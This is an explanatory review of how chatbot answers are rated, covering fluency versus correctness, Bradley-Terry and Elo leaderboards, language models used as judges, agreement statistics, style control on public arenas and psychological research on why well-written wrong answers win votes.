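# Language fluency, correctness and human preference in the evaluation of language models, and what automated judges miss

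## What do fluency, correctness and preference mean when model answers are rated?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly produce answers that no simple test can score, because two good answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common. To compare models, developers and researchers have people rate the answers, and since about 2023 they have given much of this work to other language models. Public rankings are based on these ratings, and developers use them to choose between versions of a model. A single rating combines several judgments, and how well the answer reads is only one of them.

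Suppose someone asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. One model replies: "It boils at a higher temperature. The air is thinner and colder at altitude, so the water needs more heat before it can turn to steam, which is why food takes longer to cook." Another replies: "On mountain water is boil in more low temperature, because air is press less. So food need more long time for cook." The second answer is correct despite its poor grammar. The first is fluent but wrong, and its true details about thin, cold air and longer cooking times make the mistake more believable.

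### The terms

*Language fluency* is how grammatical, natural and easy to follow a text is for a competent speaker of its language. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), an evaluation of chatbot answers in 11 Indian languages, gave raters a checklist that works well as a practical definition. It covers spelling or grammar mistakes, badly chosen words, text that does not flow, and meaning that is hard to make out. The clumsy answer fails on at least grammar and word choice.

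*Style* covers the other features of presentation, such as length, formatting, a confident tone and citations. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured it on a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. They measured each answer's length and counted its headers, bold passages and lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended this work with emoji and emotional tone. None of these measures would detect the broken grammar of the clumsy answer, so a study that adjusts for style in this sense has not adjusted for language fluency.

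Psychologists use a third term, *processing fluency*, for how easy something feels to take in, whatever its content. It describes the reader's experience, so it can differ between readers of the same paragraph. Research on rating often uses "fluency" for all three.

*Correctness* means that the claims in an answer are true and the task is solved, as checked by an expert or against a *reference answer*, a known good answer that the rater can consult. It is hard to establish. In a pilot for *Samiksha*, raters without expertise in health care found factual correctness hard to judge, so Bhat and colleagues instead asked whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it. This is a sensible question for a lay reader, but it measures trust rather than correctness, and someone who has forgotten their school physics could trust the smooth answer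 completely.

*Human preference* is which answer people choose, or how highly they rate an answer, whatever their reasons. A vote for a fluent answer counts the same whether the voter believed it or just enjoyed reading it.

### Scores and choices

Raters either score one answer on its own (a *standalone rating*) or choose between two answers to the same question (a *pairwise comparison*).

*Samiksha* used both. In its standalone ratings, an answer scored 3 for language if the rater ticked no problems, 2 for one problem, and 1 for two or more. A separate content checklist, scored the same way, covered irrelevant, incomplete, repetitive or missing material but had no box for false statements. The smooth answer could therefore get full marks on both measures, while the clumsy one would get 1 for language. The error could count only in the question about trust, and only if the rater suspected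 it.

Asking people to compare answers avoids some of the difficulty of keeping a rating scale consistent. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting website that Li and colleagues later analysed. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

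Comparing answers in pairs takes more judgments than scoring them individually, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Indian languages, tested 20 models on 20 questions in Hindi. Raters had 400 answers to score individually but 4,180 comparisons to make, including some repeated in reversed order to test for position effects. Most raters still found comparing easier because they didn't have to assess every aspect of an answer, whereas they went online to check for invented facts when scoring answers individually. People may therefore check answers less when comparing them.

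Voters in most arenas make one overall choice between answers, but in the public arena for Basque described in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), visitors could indicate separately which answer had the better content and which had the better language. For the boiling-point question, that design would let a voter choose one answer for its content and the other for its language.

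### From votes to a ranking

To turn thousands of choices into a league table, most arenas use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. Each model has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength:

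P(X beats Y) = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y)

With strengths of 16 and 9, X should win 16 votes in 25, or 64%.

Elo scores, which come from chess, express the same relation on a more familiar scale. Model X's expected chance of beating model Y is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400)), where R_X and R_Y are their ratings. *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the example of a model rated 1200 against one rated 1100, where the result is again about 0.64. With a 100-point gap, voters should therefore prefer the higher-rated model in about 64 of 100 comparisons.

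Classical Elo updates the ratings after every vote by adding K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 4, the value in *MTalk-Bench* (2025), the 1200-rated model gains 1.44 points if it wins and drops 2.56 if it loses. The same win would have earned it 2 points if the two models had been rated equally at the time, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this, as *SciArena* (2025) explains, because it uses logistic regression to find the strengths that best fit all the results at once. Chatbot Arena switched to Bradley-Terry partly for this reason, though people still often call the resulting numbers Elo scores.

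*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists requirements for the fit, including an unbiased sample of match-ups and a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other. Meeting them makes the ranking a better estimate of what voters prefer, but does not make it an estimate of correctness, because the votes are the only data in the calculation. Li and colleagues describe the difficulty as a choice between a model that is accurate but terse and one that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers, and a single score cannot show which kind of model received it.

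### Language models as judges

An *automated judge* is a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the idea and gave it its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Human ratings were slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, were of little use for open-ended questions. A strong chatbot could judge thousands of answers quickly and explain each verdict.

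Setting up such a judge takes little more than a page of instructions. Zheng and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of these six criteria, and grammar and naturalness are not included. They also told the model not to let the length or order of the answers influence it. Below the instructions they pasted the question and both answers, and they required a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. In another version, the model rated a single answer from 1 to 10.

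"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They judged six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which removes roughly a third of the votes. With ties included, the rates are 66% and 63%. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and that result did much to establish the use of language models as judges.

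The same paper found that GPT-4 sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if it held in both. They also lengthened 23 answers by restating a list without adding information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

The mathematics results are more relevant to the boiling-point example because they show wrong answers misleading GPT-4 on problems it could solve itself. Across ten questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case, it checked a shopping bill that a chatbot had totalled at $295, added 100, 90 and 90 itself, and also wrote 295. When asked the question alone, it got 280. Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6 in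 20. Having it answer in a separate step, then giving it that answer as a reference for grading, cut them to 3.

Later judges build on these variants. *JudgeBench* (2024) compares several judges, including one that only names a winner and one that first drafts its own reference answer. It also covers reward models, which score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins.

### Measuring agreement

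Claims that a judge "agrees with humans" can refer to several different calculations. The simplest is percentage agreement. If a judge and a person compare the same ten pairs of answers and pick the same winner in eight, their percentage agreement is 80%.

Some of that would happen by luck. *Kappa* corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and they agree on 84. If each accepts 50 answers, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.68. If each accepts 90, chance alone would give 82%, and kappa is only 0.11. In the second case, the judge could be nearly useless at spotting bad answers and still agree with the person 84% of the time. With random guessing as the chance level,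 GPT-4's 85% agreement in the 2023 study becomes a kappa of 0.70, and its 66% becomes 0.49. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss's kappa handles more.

*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank four models W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z. Of the six pairs, five match and one is reversed, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge instead ranks them Z, W, X, Y, three pairs match and three are reversed, so tau is 0.

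A judge can do well on rankings and less well on single verdicts, because scattered errors partly cancel when a ranking averages over many answers. In *Pariksha*, GPT-4's agreement with people was a tau of 0.76 on pairwise rankings but a kappa of only 0.49 on individual comparisons, where people's agreement with each other was 0.54. On standalone ratings, tau was 0.65 and kappa was 0.31.

A judge that scores consistently does not necessarily agree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave identical scores all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. These were weak judges scoring the output of a very weak model, so the results are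 little evidence about the best systems. They do show that repeating a judge's scoring is no substitute for comparing its scores with human ones.

### What a judge can miss, and what it is for

Critics who say that an automated judge misses fluency may mean either of two opposite failures. The judge may overlook an error because the answer is well written, as when it picks the smooth answer about the mountain. Or it may overlook bad writing that people mind. Given two correct answers, one natural and one as awkward as "water is boil in more low temperature", it may score them the same even though the awkward one bothers a native speaker.

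The same judge can be misled by confident falsehoods and also miss grammatical mistakes. Watts and colleagues looked at comparisons in which human raters found invented facts in both answers. GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of them, compared with 53% for people, and on inspection it seemed more easily misled by a confident falsehood. After a closer look at a few examples, they also found it worse than people at detecting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. Making such a judge less sensitive to polish might help with the confident falsehoods, but it would not help the judge detect grammatical mistakes.

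Whether a verdict counts as a failure depends on whether the judge is meant to estimate human preference or correctness. The two overlap when raters know the subject or take the time to check. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check answers from Chatbot Arena with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with the site's voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement with voters mostly to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors. Experiments with deliberately flawed answers, such as those in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, test the difference between preference and correctness more directly.

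An automated judge's high agreement with people does not show whether it is measuring fluency, correctness or preference. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. On graded judgments, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers warn that people and judges may appear to agree only because they share similar biases.

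On the boiling-point question, a judge built to predict preference and a judge built to establish correctness should give opposite verdicts. Suppose 64 of 100 visitors vote for the smooth answer. The preference judge should choose it too, and will then agree with 64 voters, the most any single verdict could match. The correctness judge has to choose the clumsy answer, because it is the correct one, and so disagree with those 64 visitors.

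## How often do people choose a well-written wrong answer over a correct one?

The rate depends mostly on who is judging and how serious the error is. In the closest thing to a direct test, crowd workers were about equally likely to choose a fluent answer with major factual errors and a correct answer in bad grammar. Better-briefed raters favoured the correct answer by more than three to one. Studies of programming and medical answers are similarly divided. Public leaderboards have far more votes, but the answers are rarely checked for correctness, so the votes mainly show how people respond to length and formatting.

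### Factual errors against bad grammar

Wu and Aji took 40 general questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each. One was correct. Three were fluent but had one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The last two were factually correct but written as if by an advanced learner of English, who makes spelling mistakes, or an intermediate learner, who makes grammatical ones. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words, which made 12 types. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit their type.

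Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors could be blatant, as in an answer on stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The intermediate learner's answer to the same question began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

Pairing every type with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. Some 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged them, with a delay of 20 seconds before they could submit each verdict. A panel of 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200. These people had master's degrees from English-speaking countries and attended two tutorials on the criteria, but they were not specialists in the topics. GPT-4 also judged the answers. The Elo ratings for the longer answers were:

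| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fluent | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Fluent, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Fluent, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Fluent, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Correct, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

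The Elo formula converts these ratings into expected scores, counting a tie as half a win. Against a correct answer with bad grammar, a fluent answer with major factual errors has an expected score of 51% among crowd workers and 22% among experts. If the fluent answer has only one minor error, its expected score rises to 58% among crowd workers and 54% among experts. The experts made as few as 28 comparisons per answer type, so a gap of 20 or 30 points in their ratings could easily be due to chance. Their 216-point gap between bad grammar and major errors is much harder to attribute to chance.

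The crowd's ratings are weaker evidence of a preference for polished writing than they first appear, because these workers barely distinguished good answers from bad on either accuracy or language. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd rated answers with major errors at 1030 and correct ones at 1056. When they asked about language alone, the crowd rated ungrammatical answers at 991 and clean ones at 1036. Agreement between the crowd and the experts on the overall choice was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Many workers probably read too quickly to notice either kind of flaw. Length was easier to notice, and the crowd rated long answers with major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970). The experts rated the same long answers at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029.

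Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar. This conclusion fits GPT-4 best, since it penalised bad grammar even more than major factual errors, but it does not hold for the experts when the errors were serious.

### Errors that raters miss

A confident tone seems to make errors harder to notice, and people cannot mark down errors they have not noticed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in complex language, or in simple language, and collected a fifth set of answers without any such instruction. Some crowd workers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, while others marked any errors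 they found, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

Crowd workers marked 4.3% of answers written without special instructions as factually wrong, while the researchers put the rate at 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. Assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but the crowd flagged errors in them less than a third as often. Complexity had no comparable effect, with the crowd finding errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones.

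The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style themselves and knew what they were testing, so their error rates are rough. The crowd workers did not know about the hidden instructions, and their figures alone show that they grew less suspicious as the tone became more confident. Workers who had just gone through the error checklist also gave overall quality scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores from workers who simply rated the answers.

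Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone may earn higher scores, or better answers may sound more confident. The link matters for training as well as evaluation, because developers use human preferences to adjust their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained this way, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

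Raters with the time and tools to test an answer still miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found errors in 52% of the answers. They then showed 12 programmers, mostly students, ChatGPT's answers and human ones in identical formatting. The participants each had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, but could not look up the original discussion.

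The programmers preferred the human answer in 65% of the resulting 56 pairs of ratings and ChatGPT's in 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. Multiplying 35% by 77% suggests that they preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons.

The 77% should be compared with the share of all ChatGPT's answers that were wrong. Kabir and colleagues used eight questions, and ChatGPT answered five of them (62.5%) wrongly. If the participants spread their ratings evenly over the eight questions, they preferred the wrong answer in about 43% of the comparisons where ChatGPT had made a mistake. The 43% is a rough estimate from very few people, but it measures how often people choose a wrong answer over a correct one more directly than the 77% does.

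The programmers seem to have made most of these choices because they missed the error, not because they didn't care about it. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, yet participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven said ChatGPT's logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations had misled them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. The study used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but those mistakes might not be easier to spot.

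### Medical advice, and cases where correctness wins

Much of the newer evidence concerns medicine, where the results are mixed. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the model's answers for accuracy. In three experiments with about 100 people each, lay participants rated the answers graded low in accuracy about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They were also strongly inclined to follow the advice in those low-accuracy answers.

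Readers also found the inaccurate answers easier to understand, rating them 4.56 on a five-point scale against 4.32 for the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors had typed in a hurry. One doctor's reply about taping a footballer's fingers misspells "circulation" and runs its sentences together, while the model's reply to the same question is tidy. Length and scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly between the groups, so shorter words or sentences alone don't explain the advantage.

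This study is weaker evidence that people choose wrong answers than its title suggests. Participants rated each answer on its own and never had to choose between an inaccurate answer and a better one. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had graded "maybe" rather than "no", so some of those answers may have been only doubtful.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that accuracy was by far the strongest influence on trust. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. Across all judgments, participants agreed that accurate advice was accurate 75% of the time, and wrongly agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate 23% of the time. This error rate ranged from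 11% for a conversation about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision.

Tone made little difference, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues, but participants thought the chatbot sounded confident almost regardless of its wording, so the study had little contrast in tone to test. It also had only five inaccurate conversations, which Denecke and Gabarron labelled without having a clinician check them. The results may depend as much on how easy those five were to spot as on people's general ability to detect bad advice.

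*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice on drug treatment in 70 cases. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level preferred the physicians' advice in 97% to 100% of cases. Experts reported false information in 56% of ChatGPT's responses and 17% of the physicians', while beginners reported it in 46% and 6%. However, beginners and experts also rated the physicians' language higher, so their preference doesn't show whether correctness or language mattered more.

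People's trust also depends on what is at stake. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients found a chatbot and physicians equally trustworthy on general education about cancer. On medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's responses slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians'. The panel rated trust rather than correctness, but the results suggest that polished text does not persuade people on every subject.

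When people prefer a chatbot's well-written answer, they may often be choosing a good answer rather than a wrong one. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes many studies in which people judged the chatbot's answers more complete or helpful than the physicians'. Clinicians in those studies generally found occasional inaccuracies but no major harmful errors.

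People can check answers more easily when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of conversations with the relevant source material beside them. They expressed a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%) they favoured the conversation with the higher correctness score. A language model assigned the scores, so the result shows agreement with an automated judge, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert.

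### What leaderboard votes show about style

The experiments have at most a few hundred raters each, whereas public arenas have collected hundreds of thousands of votes. *Style control* is the main method for measuring how much of a model's rating is associated with the appearance of its answers. Li and colleagues introduced it in August 2024, in a post first published as *Does style matter?* by LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena.

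The method starts from the Bradley-Terry model. On a logarithmic scale, the strengths of models A and B become numbers s_A and s_B, and their difference gives the *logit* of A's chance of winning, meaning the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Style control adds a term for each measured feature:

logit P(A wins) = (s_A − s_B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The z terms describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the strengths and the g coefficients together, and it can separate them because a model's answers vary from one question to the next. If models tend to do better than usual when their answer is longer than the rival's, the length coefficient accounts for the extra wins. The adjusted strengths estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

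Li and colleagues divide the difference between two answers on each feature by the sum of the two values, so that a given difference in length counts for more when the answers are short. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. They then put the features on a common scale so that the coefficients refer to a typical difference between answers.

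Length mattered most. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the published coefficients as 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Being one standard deviation longer than its rival multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, which raises an even chance to 56%. After adjustment for these features, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

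The adjusted ranking has been the default view on the site, now called Arena, since May 2025. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues used the same method for their own arena, where visitors compared chat models that AI agents had trained from a common starting point. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's own chat version of the starting model led the best agent-trained model by 1182 to 1161 before the adjustment and by 1095 to 1094 after it.

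In that arena's first round of voting, the number of list items had the largest coefficient, at 0.294, and the estimate for length was not clearly different from zero. In the second round, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.394. One model's adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Style control is supposed to remove the advantage of length itself, but the longer answers may have contained more of what visitors wanted, or a simple correction may not work well for answers as short as the model's earlier ones.

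The most detailed recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. In a regression on bold text alone, each extra standard deviation of bold was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19% when the regression included other formatting, and to 11% when it also included length and several measures of language. These features tend to occur together, so a regression that omits one attributes its effect to the others.

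In the full analysis, length raised the odds by 8% and vocabulary variety by 17%, while readability formulas added almost nothing. Vocabulary variety does not measure language fluency, since technical terms can raise it.

These effects are small on any single vote, since 11% higher odds turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. They can still rearrange a ranking, because models differ consistently in style and many have similar ratings. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The live Compar:IA site also applies style control by default, and when Zilinskas and colleagues switched style control on there in July 2026, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first.

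Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether the adjustment brings a ranking closer to models' measured ability. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that adjusting for formatting made the ranking a better guide to ability. Stronger models may write longer and better-organised answers, in which case the adjustment removes useful information along with any bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

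Arena similarly cautions that positive wording may go together with better answers, which complicates its later adjustment for emotional tone. Only an experiment that changes the style and keeps the content can separate the two. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to such an experiment for word choice. Participants compared variants of a text with more or fewer of the words that preference training seems to encourage. They chose the variant with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when the text included "nuanced", which may have struck readers as a sign of AI writing.

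### Weighing fluency against correctness

Leaderboard regressions leave out correctness, and most of the experiments do not measure language fluency separately. To find out which counts for more, a study has to measure both in the same comparisons and fit a model such as:

logit P(A preferred) = b_f × (fluency difference) + b_c × (correctness difference)

Each difference is A's score minus B's. The coefficient b_f is the change in the log odds when A is one unit more fluent than B and equally correct, and b_c is the change when A is one unit more correct than B and equally fluent.

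Suppose raters score fluency from 1 to 5, correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b_f is 0.5, and b_c is 1.2. If the smooth, wrong answer about boiling water is three points more fluent than the clumsy, right one, its logit is 0.5 × 3 − 1.2 = 0.3, and 57% of people choose it. If it is only two points more fluent, the logit is −0.2 and 45% choose it. People split evenly when the gap is 2.4 points. Most people can therefore prefer the wrong answer even though b_c is more than twice b_f.

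The size of each coefficient depends on the unit its variable is measured in. If correctness ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, b_c would be 0.012 and look tiny beside b_f, but every predicted vote would stay the same. The claim that "fluency counts for more than correctness" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how much of each is being compared.

In Wu and Aji's results, the weight of correctness relative to fluency depended on who the raters were and how serious the factual errors were. Elo ratings are logits on another scale, so subtracting them gives the effect of each flaw. With the experts, bad grammar lowered a correct answer's rating by 54 points, and several major factual errors lowered a fluent answer's by 270. By this measure, correctness counted for five times as much as fluency. When the fluent answer had a single minor factual error, the drop was only 25 points,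 so correctness counted for about half as much as fluency. With the crowd, bad grammar lowered the rating by 76 points, major errors by 66 and one minor error by 17, so fluency counted for more in both comparisons, though only narrowly against major errors.

Measuring both variables in standard deviations gives them a common unit, but the size of that unit depends on the answers in the study. If all the answers are nearly perfect in grammar, a standard deviation of fluency is a difference that few readers would notice, and its coefficient will be small even if those readers strongly dislike bad grammar. An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues had this problem. They had crowd workers look for ten kinds of error in 900 answers and used a regression to estimate how much each lowered the overall score. The estimated effect was largest for refusing to answer, much smaller for factual errors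 and zero for fluency errors. But only about 1% of the answers contained a fluency error, which is too few to show how raters treat such errors.

Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because they standardise the plain difference between two answers, while Li and colleagues standardise the relative difference. The gap between 8% higher odds on Compar:IA and 28% on Chatbot Arena is therefore not evidence that French voters care less about length.

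Wu and Aji's experiment is the only one of these that planted both language errors and factual errors, but it never put both in the same answer, so it cannot fully test the equation. *Samiksha*, the evaluation in Indian languages, recorded language and content separately but did not check whether the claims were true. The Basque arena let visitors vote separately on content and language, but the content votes still record preference rather than correctness.

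The equation also assumes that an error counts equally against an answer, however well it reads. The results on assertive tone give reason to doubt this, since people flagged fewer errors in confident answers. If fluent language hides errors in the same way, b_c will be smaller for fluent answers than for awkward ones. A study could test this with four versions of each answer: right and fluent, right and awkward, wrong and fluent, and wrong and awkward. If people pick the right answer less reliably when both are fluent than when both are awkward, fluency is making errors harder to see, in addition to being something readers like.

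## Why does good writing sway people who are asked to judge quality?

Readers notice clumsy prose at once, but finding a factual error takes time or knowledge. This probably explains more of the appeal of well-written wrong answers than the better-known theory that easy reading makes a claim feel true. The evidence for that theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Readers may also trust good writing out of habit, because human authors who write well are often competent.

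### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

Psychologists study processing fluency by making a text easier or harder to take in without changing its content. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many ways to do this, including changing the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting or a font, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. If such a change alters people's opinion of the content, the difference in ease is probably responsible.

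In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 students whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared in colours that stood out against a white background, and others in fainter colours. Students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance predicts, and the clear ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, which would place the average judgment of a clear statement above about 55% of the judgments of faint ones.

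Later studies have not always found even this much of an effect. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which colour contrast had no effect on judged truth. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

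Repetition has a better-established effect. In a typical experiment, people read some statements and later judge whether those and some new ones are true. They tend to believe the repeated ones more. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies tending to report large effects. The usual explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. But repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory, and these experiments do not vary how well a statement reads.

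Alter and Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review that ease of processing influences judgment in the same way whatever produces it. If they are right, the results on repetition should carry over to good prose. Direct tests of wording have had mixed results. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh reported in 2000 that statements seemed truer when they rhymed. In a thesis on truth judgments, Henderson tried to replicate a finding that people believe concretely worded statements more than abstract ones, but two experiments showed no effect large enough to be of interest.

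People may also think better of an author whose writing is easy to read. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Seventy-one Stanford students each read one version and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance, the originals averaged 0.67 and the long-word versions −2.1.

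Swapping in longer words by rule may simply have made the essays worse, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing long words with shorter ones in a sociology dissertation abstract. Students who read the simplified version rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original.

Two further experiments changed the appearance of the text but not its words. A hard-to-read font lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. But when the print was faint because the printer was low on toner, students rated the author higher, at 5.0 instead of 4.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that students could see the faint print had nothing to do with the author, and overcorrected for its effect on their judgment.

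These experiments were small, with 51 students in the font study and 27 in the toner study. Standard tests on the published statistics give p-values of about 0.09 for the long words and 0.10 for the font, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in ten. The results suggest an effect but don't establish it.

Ratings of chatbot answers also show little sign that easy reading makes claims feel true. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the complexity of an answer's wording made little difference to how many errors crowd workers reported. If easy reading made claims feel true, they should have reported clearly fewer errors in the simply worded answers.

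### The cost of finding an error

Good writing can win votes even if it has no effect on what feels true. Suppose a rater compares a smooth wrong answer with an awkward correct one. With probability d the rater spots the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise the rater picks the smoother answer with probability s. Then:

P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − d) × s

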